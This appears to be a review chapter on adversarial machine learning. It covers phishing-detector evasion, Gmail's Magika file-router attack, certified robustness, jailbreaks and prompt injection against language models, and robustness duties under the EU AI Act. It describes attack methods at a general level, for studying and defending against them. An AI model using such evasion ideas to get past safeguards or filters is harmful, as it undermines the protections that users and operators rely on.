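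A phishing page imitates a real website to collect passwords. One company's phishing detector combines several image classifiers, including one that recognises logos and one that finds login forms. It sends pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs and sent 9,174 to the analysts.

Two of the authors went through about 4,600 screenshots from this queue to find 100 pages that could be adversarial examples. The other 4,500 looked unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo or because a site such as Netflix kept changing its background. Distribution shift therefore caused most of the uncertain cases, even in a security product.

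The 100 disguised pages used simple tricks, often more than one per page. The most common were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the name and 13 left out the logo, including six that left out both. Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Under the broad definition, all 100 pages are adversarial examples, since someone apparently designed them to mislead the detector. But Apruzzese and colleagues saw little in common between these pages and the images that gradient attacks produce.

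Apruzzese and colleagues don't claim to have proved that no attacker used gradients. Nobody can reliably tell from a finished page whether its maker computed a gradient or guessed. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The sample may also exclude successful gradient attacks, because analysts saw only the pages that the detector was unsure about. A successful attack might well make the detector confidently wrong, and the page would then never have entered the queue. Even if the reviewers could have recognised every gradient attack, finding none among 100 disguised pages would be consistent with gradient attacks making up as much as about 3% of such pages.

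### The system around the model

Researchers usually attack a single model, but a spammer on Facebook faces four layers of defence:

- *Automation* looks for bots and scripts, and so hinders anyone who wants to query the system thousands of times.
- *Access* checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
- *Activity* looks for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's, such as posting unusually fast.
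- *Application* judges the content itself, using deep-learning models for things such as nudity and hate speech.

Most research on evading a content filter concerns a model like those in the last layer. A spammer has to get past all four layers, and usually can't tell which one stopped a post. A separate step then decides whether to remove the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. The same post may get different responses at different times. A black-box attack that relies on improving the input after each response works badly when the responses are late, ambiguous or inconsistent.

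This description reflects Facebook's own experience and gives no figures for how much spam gets through. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that having many components doesn't make a system strong. The phishing detector had several, and a blurred logo could still cause it to make errors.

The wider view can also reveal attacks that a test of the model would miss. In one cited study, real self-driving cars stopped for "phantom" human figures with no depth. The cars responded as their designers intended, since stopping is the safe choice when a person might be in the road, but an attacker could use this to stop traffic.

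People who build machine learning systems tend to think of them as a whole. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups, who often described one or more pipelines that used machine learning in several places.

### What 88 security papers studied

To compare these cases with research, Apruzzese and colleagues went through the papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Their slides give the total as 1,549, of which 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

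Of the 88 papers, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% ran their tests on images. Only 5% used data on malware, phishing or network intrusion, although the papers came from security conferences. A fifth ran experiments on real systems. Just over half released their code.

Some 27% of the papers didn't mention costs, and only three gave a figure in dollars. Papers on attacks generally measured cost by the number of queries, and none counted the attacker's working time.

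Query counts can be a misleading measure of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the team with the fewest queries won. The winners used about half as many queries as the third-placed team, but they were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. If everyone had worked each day until they finished, the winners would have spent seven times as much labour. Calendar days are a poor measure of labour here, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing, but the ranking of the attacks clearly depends on whether labour is counted. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated its attack, and may have spent the least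 human time.

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that papers used terms for attackers inconsistently. An attacker who knows everything about the model except its training data is "white-box" in one paper and "gray-box" in another. They recommend dropping these terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero.

They mainly recommend writing threat models that cover the whole system and include the costs to both attacker and defender. A designer would first estimate roughly how likely an attack is by asking whether its benefit justifies its cost to the attacker. The designer would then combine that likelihood with the possible damage to get the risk, and compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure. They also ask companies to publish outlines of their systems and offer rewards for finding flaws, and ask researchers to release code without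 fear of being shamed for mistakes.

They stress that each of the 88 papers is sound and that testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge is legitimate research, but they criticise what the papers leave out as a group. They also defend work on attackers with limited knowledge, which researchers sometimes dismiss as security through obscurity. A defence that works only while the attacker lacks some information can still be useful if most real attackers lack it.

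### What access companies give to outsiders

The people who run AI systems can partly answer whether attackers lack that information. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners, each of whom described one AI project. The survey asked what employees, clients and outsiders could see or change. The paper compares the answers with what six well-known types of attack require. The table covers the attacks most relevant to this report, along with attacks on training data.

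| Attack | What the attacker needs | How practice differs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model's parameters, and a way to submit altered inputs | Companies often restrict access to the model |
| Black-box evasion | A way to submit altered inputs, and usually to see the outputs | Attackers can make fewer queries than papers assume |
| Poisoning and backdoors | A way to alter training data | Attackers can alter a smaller share of the data than papers assume |
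| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see the outputs | Attackers can make fewer queries than papers assume |

Companies generally let people submit inputs to a model and see the outputs, or allowed neither. Industrial datasets also often had fewer features than those in research papers, which matters because a linear classifier becomes more vulnerable to a coordinated change as the number of features grows.

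Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. But they also found that the basic assumptions behind all six attacks hold in some real projects, and they note that some published attacks need few queries. The winners of the phishing contest also needed only 320 queries for ten pages, so a limit on queries is weak protection against an expert.

The survey's respondents may not be typical, because the team recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online groups. The team also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about attacks on deployed language models. It measured the access that companies intend to give, whereas an attacker may steal a model, bribe an employee or, as happened with Gmail, download a public copy.

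### When robustness is worth its price

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that if attackers are rare and have little access, a company might do better to leave its model undefended and protect the system in other ways. They distinguish robustness, the model's resistance to attack, from security, which includes how people build, check and deploy the model.

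They support the argument with a simple cost model, which resembles Goodfellow's ImageNet calculation but gives errors caused by attacks a cost of their own. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A-z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on clean ones. The expected costs per input are

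$$\text{ordinary: } (1-p)(1-A)\,c_n+p\,c_a,\qquad \text{robust: } (1-A+z)\big[(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a\big].$$

Setting them equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z=pA$. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Few defences stay that close to the ordinary model's accuracy. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of accuracy on clean inputs, so by this formula it would be worth using only if attacks made up more than 8.3% of inputs. Allowing for the classifier's 45.8% accuracy under attack raises that threshold to about 15%.

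Training costs make robust training even harder to justify. If every error costs $c$, the robust model saves $(pA-z)\,c$ per prediction. When an error costs a dollar, attacks make up 5% of inputs, and accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, the saving is 2.75 cents, so it takes about 3.6 million predictions to recover an extra \$100,000 in training costs. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. That looks too high for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where seven attack steps per update multiply the computing by roughly eight.

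The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, which the authors call unrealistic. When a bank approves an ordinary loan by mistake, it may recover the money through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. In their example, if an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, a robust model with 86.3% accuracy is good enough. If it costs 100 times as much, 47.3% is enough. No bank would use a model that wrongly approves or rejects about half its customers, so the last figure shows that the formula can give impractical results.

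The case for ordinary safeguards is stronger for some attacks than for others. Cryptographic signatures can help keep poisoned data out of a training set. Differential privacy protects against leaks by limiting how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Neither prevents evasion, where the attacker alters an input at the time of use. For evasion, a company would have to rely on measures such as Facebook's checks on accounts and behaviour.

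Raff and colleagues accept that robust models are worth building where an attack is realistic and its cost is high, and they name fraud detection as a likely target. Their advice to most other companies may well be right, but it requires an estimate of $p$, and the evidence on phishing doesn't reliably show how often gradient attacks occur.

### What a certificate guarantees

A company that does need a robust model might want certified robustness, which offers a proof rather than just a good score against known attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who work on such proofs, warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate is easily mistaken for a proof of security.

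One widely used method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, has the network classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. Suppose that at least a share $p_1$ of noisy copies get that answer and at most a share $p_2$ get any other single answer. Then the most common answer stays the same for every change whose $\ell_2$ length is below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

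where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in the noise argument of Ford and colleagues. With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_1=0.99$ and $p_2=0.01$, the radius is 0.23, the same distance as for a linear model with a 1% error rate in noise, but here it is a guaranteed minimum whatever the shape of the network's boundary. (Since the shares come from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.)

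A radius of 0.23 is small. A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by less than a sixth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Other methods avoid sampling by tracing the range of values that each layer of the network could produce, but they restrict the network's design and need a lot of time and memory for large networks.

The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, with probability 0.75. The method certifies all of the classifier's answers, including the wrong ones. This causes no confusion in a research paper, because the researchers know the true labels and count only correct answers. A deployed system has no true labels to check against, and it may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. If the altered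 image lies well inside the region for the wrong label, the method will certify the wrong answer.

Certification still protects against an attacker who moves the image by less than its certified radius, because the model would have given the original image the same label. But attackers don't have to stay within that radius, and even a small rotation can exceed it. The certified MNIST model that Tramèr and colleagues examined also kept giving the same answer when people agreed that the digit had changed.

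Certificates can even help attackers who can see them, because an attacker who knows the radius can skip searching within it, which makes the search more efficient. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade companies to drop other protections. They don't show that any company has done so, and part of their complaint is about wording. But it is hard to dispute their technical point that a certificate covers one model, one input and one kind of change, and that an attacker can choose to work outside all three.

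### Why gradient attacks might go unseen

The view that gradient attacks are mainly a laboratory tool is still common four years after the phishing study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls them impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders can't query these systems and the features of network traffic constrain one another. However, it cites Apruzzese for the lack of real cases, so it adds no new observations.

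Besides impracticality, one explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that investigators would rarely recognise an attack that used adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could identify these examples after an attack.

Another possibility is that attackers don't need gradients yet. If blurring a logo works, a phisher has no reason to do anything cleverer. In a 2022 exchange quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that computing an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. The effort required could fall quickly once somebody has built such a tool and others can copy it. Defenders could also give attackers more reason to use gradients by blocking the simpler tricks.

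### Gmail's file router

Attackers might also find a system where the gradient attack is the easy option. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found one in Gmail, which they describe in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. All of them, including Nicholas Carlini, worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

Gmail doesn't have the resources to run its most advanced malware scanners on every attachment. It first checks for known malware, then identifies the file's type so it can send the file to a scanner specialised in that type. It identifies types partly with Magika, a neural network that Google had released to the public. According to Google, Magika let Gmail send 11% more files to specialised scanners for malicious documents. Magika's developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to withstand attacks.

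The researchers attacked this sorting step, which was much easier to fool than the scanners behind it. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they got Magika to misidentify its type in 90% of cases. The file would then go to a scanner meant for a different file type. Working with Gmail's engineers and sending files only to themselves, they also showed that the method could get malware past the whole pipeline.

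The public and production versions of Magika had identical parameters, so an attack computed on one also worked on the other. This is easier than the usual transfer between separately trained models, where many attacks fail. Even so, the case contradicts the common assumption that outsiders lack white-box access to deployed systems. The 90% figure applies to Magika alone. The test of the full pipeline was a proof of concept, and the researchers assumed that the malware was new enough to pass the first check.

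They then developed a defence that relies partly on keeping a small amount of information secret, as many security systems do. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. Google has deployed this version in Gmail. The public release had made the attack easier, but had also let researchers study and fix a real system.

The study shows that a gradient attack on a major production system was practical, but not that any criminal had used one. It also qualifies the advice of Raff and colleagues. Gmail had the kind of layered system that both they and Apruzzese and colleagues describe, but one undefended model weakened the layers behind it.

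Attackers who change more than 50 bytes might also succeed against the defence more often than the reported 20%. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes because this makes defences easy to compare, but they point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as useful to an attacker if it still does its damage. They aim to make Magika hard enough to fool that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have solved adversarial examples.

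## The move from image classifiers to language models

Over the past few years, research on attacks has shifted towards large language models. Robey's thesis, for instance, starts with perturbed images, moves on to distribution shift and ends with language models. Gmail's file router picks from a fixed list of file types, so anyone can check whether an attack made it pick the wrong one. But a language model writes free text, and much of what people ask it has no single right answer.

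A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. A prompt injection is an instruction an attacker places in material a language model reads, such as a web page, to make the model do or reveal something without authorisation.

### Why norm bounds don't carry over

A pixel value can change by as little as 0.03, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which have no intermediate values between them. This makes gradients much less useful to an attacker. One could limit the number of changed words instead of the size of pixel changes, but adding "not" changes a sentence by one word and reverses its meaning.

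A bound would also have little purpose. In image research, it keeps the correct label the same, but harmful instructions are harmful whatever the prompt was, so the attacker doesn't need to start from a given input. Let $H$ be 1 if a model's output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's problem changes from

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\qquad\text{to}\qquad \max_{x\in\mathcal X} H\big(f_\theta(x)\big),$$

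where $\mathcal X$ is the set of all possible prompts and $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's reply. The new expression has no original input, no correct label and no $\varepsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues would have called this an unconstrained attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only part of what the model reads, but can write anything there.

Some attackers can change the model too. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further to remove its safeguards. If attackers could retrain image classifiers, research on making those classifiers robust would be pointless, since an attacker could train the classifier to be inaccurate.

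### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr discuss the move to language models in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). Carlini and Tramèr had spent years breaking image defences. The paper argues that adversarial problems, already hard for image classifiers, are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate for language models. It warns that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. The table summarises the paper's comparison.

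| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | A given image, within a norm bound | The whole prompt or part of it, and sometimes the weights |
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A harmful output or an unauthorised action |
| Who finds the strongest attacks | Programs that follow gradients | Often human experts |
| How researchers score an attack | They compare the label with the right answer | They usually ask another language model |
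| How they check that a defence leaves the model useful | Accuracy on a fixed test set | No single test covers every use |
| What they test | A fixed model | Often a private service that changes without notice |

The lack of strong automatic attacks also hurts defenders. Adversarial training needs a method that uses little compute to generate attacks close to the worst case at every step. For language models, developers mostly train on known attacks or add separate classifiers to catch bad inputs and outputs. Rando and colleagues say there is no well-defined way to quantify the security these measures provide.

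Attacks on language models are also hard to score. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without special expertise struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. A language model acting as judge may count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge. A defence could even run the same judge on every output and block whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score while still letting through any harmful output the judge misses.

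Rando and colleagues check six research areas against a list of seven such difficulties. Jailbreaks and prompt injections each involve six of them. Attacks on training data involve all seven, partly because retraining a large model with and without the poisoned data can cost millions of dollars.

They also argue that it is hard to check that a language model never reveals dangerous knowledge, because the same knowledge can take many forms. This answers the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label.

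### What this means for the earlier calls

Research on language models now has much of what the critics of $\ell_p$ research wanted. Attackers can submit any input they like, and the failures matter outside the laboratory. But the field no longer has the fixed task that let RobustBench compare defences.

Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state in each paper whether the work addresses a real security weakness or is meant to advance scientific understanding. For security, they accept work on vaguely defined problems when the potential harm is clear and immediate, so they aren't calling for everyone to return to small perturbations. For science, they recommend narrow, formal problems, which might limit the length of an attack or the changes it makes to a sentence. They see little hope of solving broader problems if researchers can't solve these. Gilmer and colleagues offered a similar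 choice in 2018, but they considered narrow problems a reasonable option, while Rando and colleagues think such problems are necessary for science.

A problem can have a clear test for failure without limiting the attacker's inputs, though. The bird-or-bicycle contest was designed that way, and so are some tests of prompt injection. A tester can give a model a simulated mailbox and check whether it sends an email it shouldn't, so no judge has to decide whether the email is harmful. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that such tests measure success precisely, but say that adding new tasks takes a lot of work and that the simulated settings limit the tests.

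Developers report that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general but say worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful content under some attack. They later gave the paper a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The new title goes further than their argument supports, because if nobody can reliably measure worst-case robustness, nobody can show whether it has improved.

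### Prompt sensitivity and strict marking

Most people who type a clumsy prompt aren't trying to attack the model. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-adversarial" for changes to a prompt that make no difference to a human reader, such as typos or a different layout.

Early results showed that such changes could greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best.

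Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of this variation across prompts on rigid scoring. Some tests ignore the model's reply and compare only the probabilities it gives to the answer options. Others search the reply for an exact phrase, and mark a right answer wrong if it is worded differently. Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge the replies. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

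That is strong evidence about average scores, but weaker evidence about individual answers. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The template affected whether the answer was right for the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, but the 27% may matter more to a user who asks a question only once.

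### Typos, padding and paraphrase

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on altered versions of existing benchmarks. They made four groups of changes:

- *Word-level* changes add typos or extra spaces, delete common words, and split or merge words.
- *Padding* puts characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.
- *Added context* includes personas and emotional phrases.
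- *Paraphrase* rewords the question.

A language model and three human experts checked samples of the altered prompts, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under whichever change in the group lowered its score most, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The number after an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

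| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lower every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and larger models lose only slightly less. Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem. The losses from padding are more erratic, and strict marking could explain some of them. The models had to reply with the letter of an answer, so a small model that gave the right answer in another form might have lost marks.

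All these losses are for the worst change in each group, so a typical change causes a smaller loss. Chance also inflates them somewhat, because the team ran each test only once and then picked the lowest score.

The team also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The variance splits into two parts:

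$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big].$$

The left-hand part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the right-hand part is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. If a model answers four questions, getting two right in every version, one wrong in every version and one right in half the versions, the total variance is 0.234, and the form of the prompt accounts for 0.0625 of it, or 27%. Romanou and colleagues found that this share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

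These effects matter when choosing a model from a leaderboard, because a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Paraphrasing did little harm to most of the models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the language model they used to paraphrase the questions may have standardised the wording and made the questions easier. But *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms cut one Mistral model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 9.4 points from 80.0%. Rearranging the grammar cut it by only 2.0 points.

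### Irrelevant text

People also give language models long documents that have little to do with the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested an extreme case by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. They used ten such passages and up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without a passage and twice with each passage.

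Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in accuracy on question $i$. The average of $\Delta_i$ over $N$ questions can be zero even when many answers change. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 30% to 70% on another, the average change is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore define instability as the average size of the change, regardless of its direction:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

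In this example, the instability is 40 points. They also report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Because the scores are noisy, the worst tenth would show a loss even if the passages had no effect, so they subtract an estimate of the loss due to chance.

These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models ran without reasoning or, in Gemini's case, with as little as possible. The last three columns are in percentage points.

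| Model | Accuracy without passages (%) | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's average score hardly changes, but it loses about 16 points on the worst tenth of the questions. The affected questions differ from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro, so a developer can't use one model's risky questions to check another. By contrast, the same adversarial image often fools several networks.

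Reasoning helped GPT-4.1. When Zhang and colleagues told it to work step by step, its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. But *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that reasoning gave no protection when 38 models took a graduate economics exam with an irrelevant passage added. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, whether or not the models reasoned.

This is probably because made-up words give a model nothing to reason about, while a passage about economics looks relevant. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models reasoned for longer and were less accurate when the irrelevant material resembled the question more closely. *QMFOL* (2026), a set of logic puzzles, also separates the effect of content from that of length. Adding 600 tokens of filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.7%. Adding 20 irrelevant but plausible rules lowered a Claude 4.6 model's accuracy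 from 85.9% to 76.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%, so some models can ignore even this sort of distraction.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness improve together

Robustness to harmless changes can be measured by the average result or the worst one, and selecting the worst is a step towards an adversarial attack. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested GPT-5 on paraphrases of factual questions that the model had already answered correctly. On one dataset, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 9.8% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 25.3% of the questions. If each paraphrase had failed independently, the second figure would have been about 40%, so the failures must cluster on certain questions. Some failures may be due to chance, since a model can also get a question wrong when it is repeated word for word.

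Ordinary changes to a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it, can also affect how well attacks work. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports tests that varied only the system prompt and kept the model and the jailbreak the same. The new prompts were ordinary text unrelated to safety, but they substantially changed the attack's success rate. A safety score measured with one system prompt may therefore not hold for a company that writes its own.

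This doesn't mean that a cure for one weakness will cure the other. Zhou and colleagues found that random changes to a prompt often push a model's internal scores in a consistent direction. For a score $M$ and a random change $\delta$, the average push is

$$\mathbb E_\delta\big[M(x+\delta)\big]-M(x).$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above 0. It gives +1 to a question whose answer is "yes" and −1 to one whose answer is "no". If typos lower both scores by 1.5, the "yes" question drops to −0.5 and the model wrongly answers "no". Adding 0.75 to every score makes the model right on both questions, with or without typos. Zhou and colleagues used corrections like this on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method helps only in some cases, and it relies on the changes being random, whereas an attacker would look for a change that pushes the score further than the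 correction allows.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares natural changes with matched adversarial ones in language models. The measure used partly determined which changes did the most damage, and the results didn't support a single ranking of model families by robustness.

The evidence on whether larger language models are more robust is mixed. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), the computing needed for one type of attack grew about twentyfold between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, and the attack's success rate at a fixed setting fell from 99% to 73%. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports that among small models able to learn a task from examples in the prompt, those with more capacity tolerated a larger share of false examples. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found no such pattern in reward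 models, which score the answers of other models during training. The middle of three sizes, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to attack. All these models are small by current standards.

More capable models aren't reliably more robust in the non-adversarial sense either. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models can predict what a short program will output. GPT-5.2 got 99% right on the standard inputs but was much less reliable on new ones. When the new input made the program crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time, compared with 72% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The paper links this to the way models trained to follow instructions tend to produce a plausible output even when the program would fail.

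Further training can make a model more or less robust. In *Risk Under Pressure*, the open model Tulu 3 became harder to attack at some stages of its training and easier at others. Zhang and colleagues found that training a raw model to be an assistant often made it less stable. After this training, the MMLU score of Google's Gemma-4-12B rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its loss on the worst tenth of the questions also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

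## Separate duties for errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act deals with accidental errors and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs and sets a separate duty for each. Companies that sell AI systems in the EU therefore have less choice than researchers about whether to treat problems such as typos and jailbreaks together or apart.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its duties don't apply yet. It resembles a product-safety law, and most of its detailed requirements concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that needs an outside safety check before sale, such as many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to show that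 the system complies.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers robustness and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise inside the system or in its surroundings, especially when it interacts with people or other systems. Permitted solutions include backups and fail-safe plans.

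The same paragraph requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose a hospital's classifier misses faint tumours, busy radiologists trust it, and their reports become its new training labels. The classifier then learns to label scans with faint tumours as healthy, and misses more of them.

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, "model flaws" and adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This description is close to the broad definition that Goodfellow came to prefer. It would include a phishing page with a blurred logo, so a provider that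 tested only tiny pixel changes would cover a small part of what the paragraph describes.

The Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, also separate errors from attacks. Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the errors and faults that a robust system should handle. Recital 76 concerns "malicious third parties" and extends cybersecurity to the computers and networks the system runs on.

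### Legal and technical meanings of robustness

Nolte, Rateike and Finck compare these provisions with machine-learning research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They match paragraph 4 with non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. The legal meaning of "robustness" is therefore almost the reverse of the common research meaning. Drenkow and colleagues found that vision papers about "robust" networks often dealt only with attacks. A lawyer who asks an engineer for evidence of robustness may well receive results for attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD), rather than for the errors that paragraph 4 covers.

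Other writers on the Act don't follow this division. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies "robustness" in Article 15 to resistance to deliberate attempts to get around a system's safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups data drift, component faults and adversarial attacks under "technical robustness and safety". Nolte and colleagues' reading fits the text better, since paragraph 5 names adversarial examples and paragraph 4 doesn't mention attackers.

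Their analysis also identifies several ambiguities. Under the older EU Cybersecurity Act, for example, a cyber threat includes any event that could damage or disrupt a system, whether or not anyone intended it. The AI Act divides these threats between robustness and cybersecurity, so a security specialist used to the older law might expect paragraph 5 to cover accidents too.

The Act is also unclear about how much resilience it demands. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". The second phrase could be stricter, requiring everything feasible, or softer, requiring only what is feasible. The drafting history suggests a softening, since the earlier draft quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) required systems to "be resilient" to errors, without qualification. The opening sentence of paragraph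 5 still has no such qualification, and nobody could meet it literally, given that the best CIFAR-10 defence fails on about a quarter of attacked images. But the paragraph also calls for solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which allows a more realistic reading.

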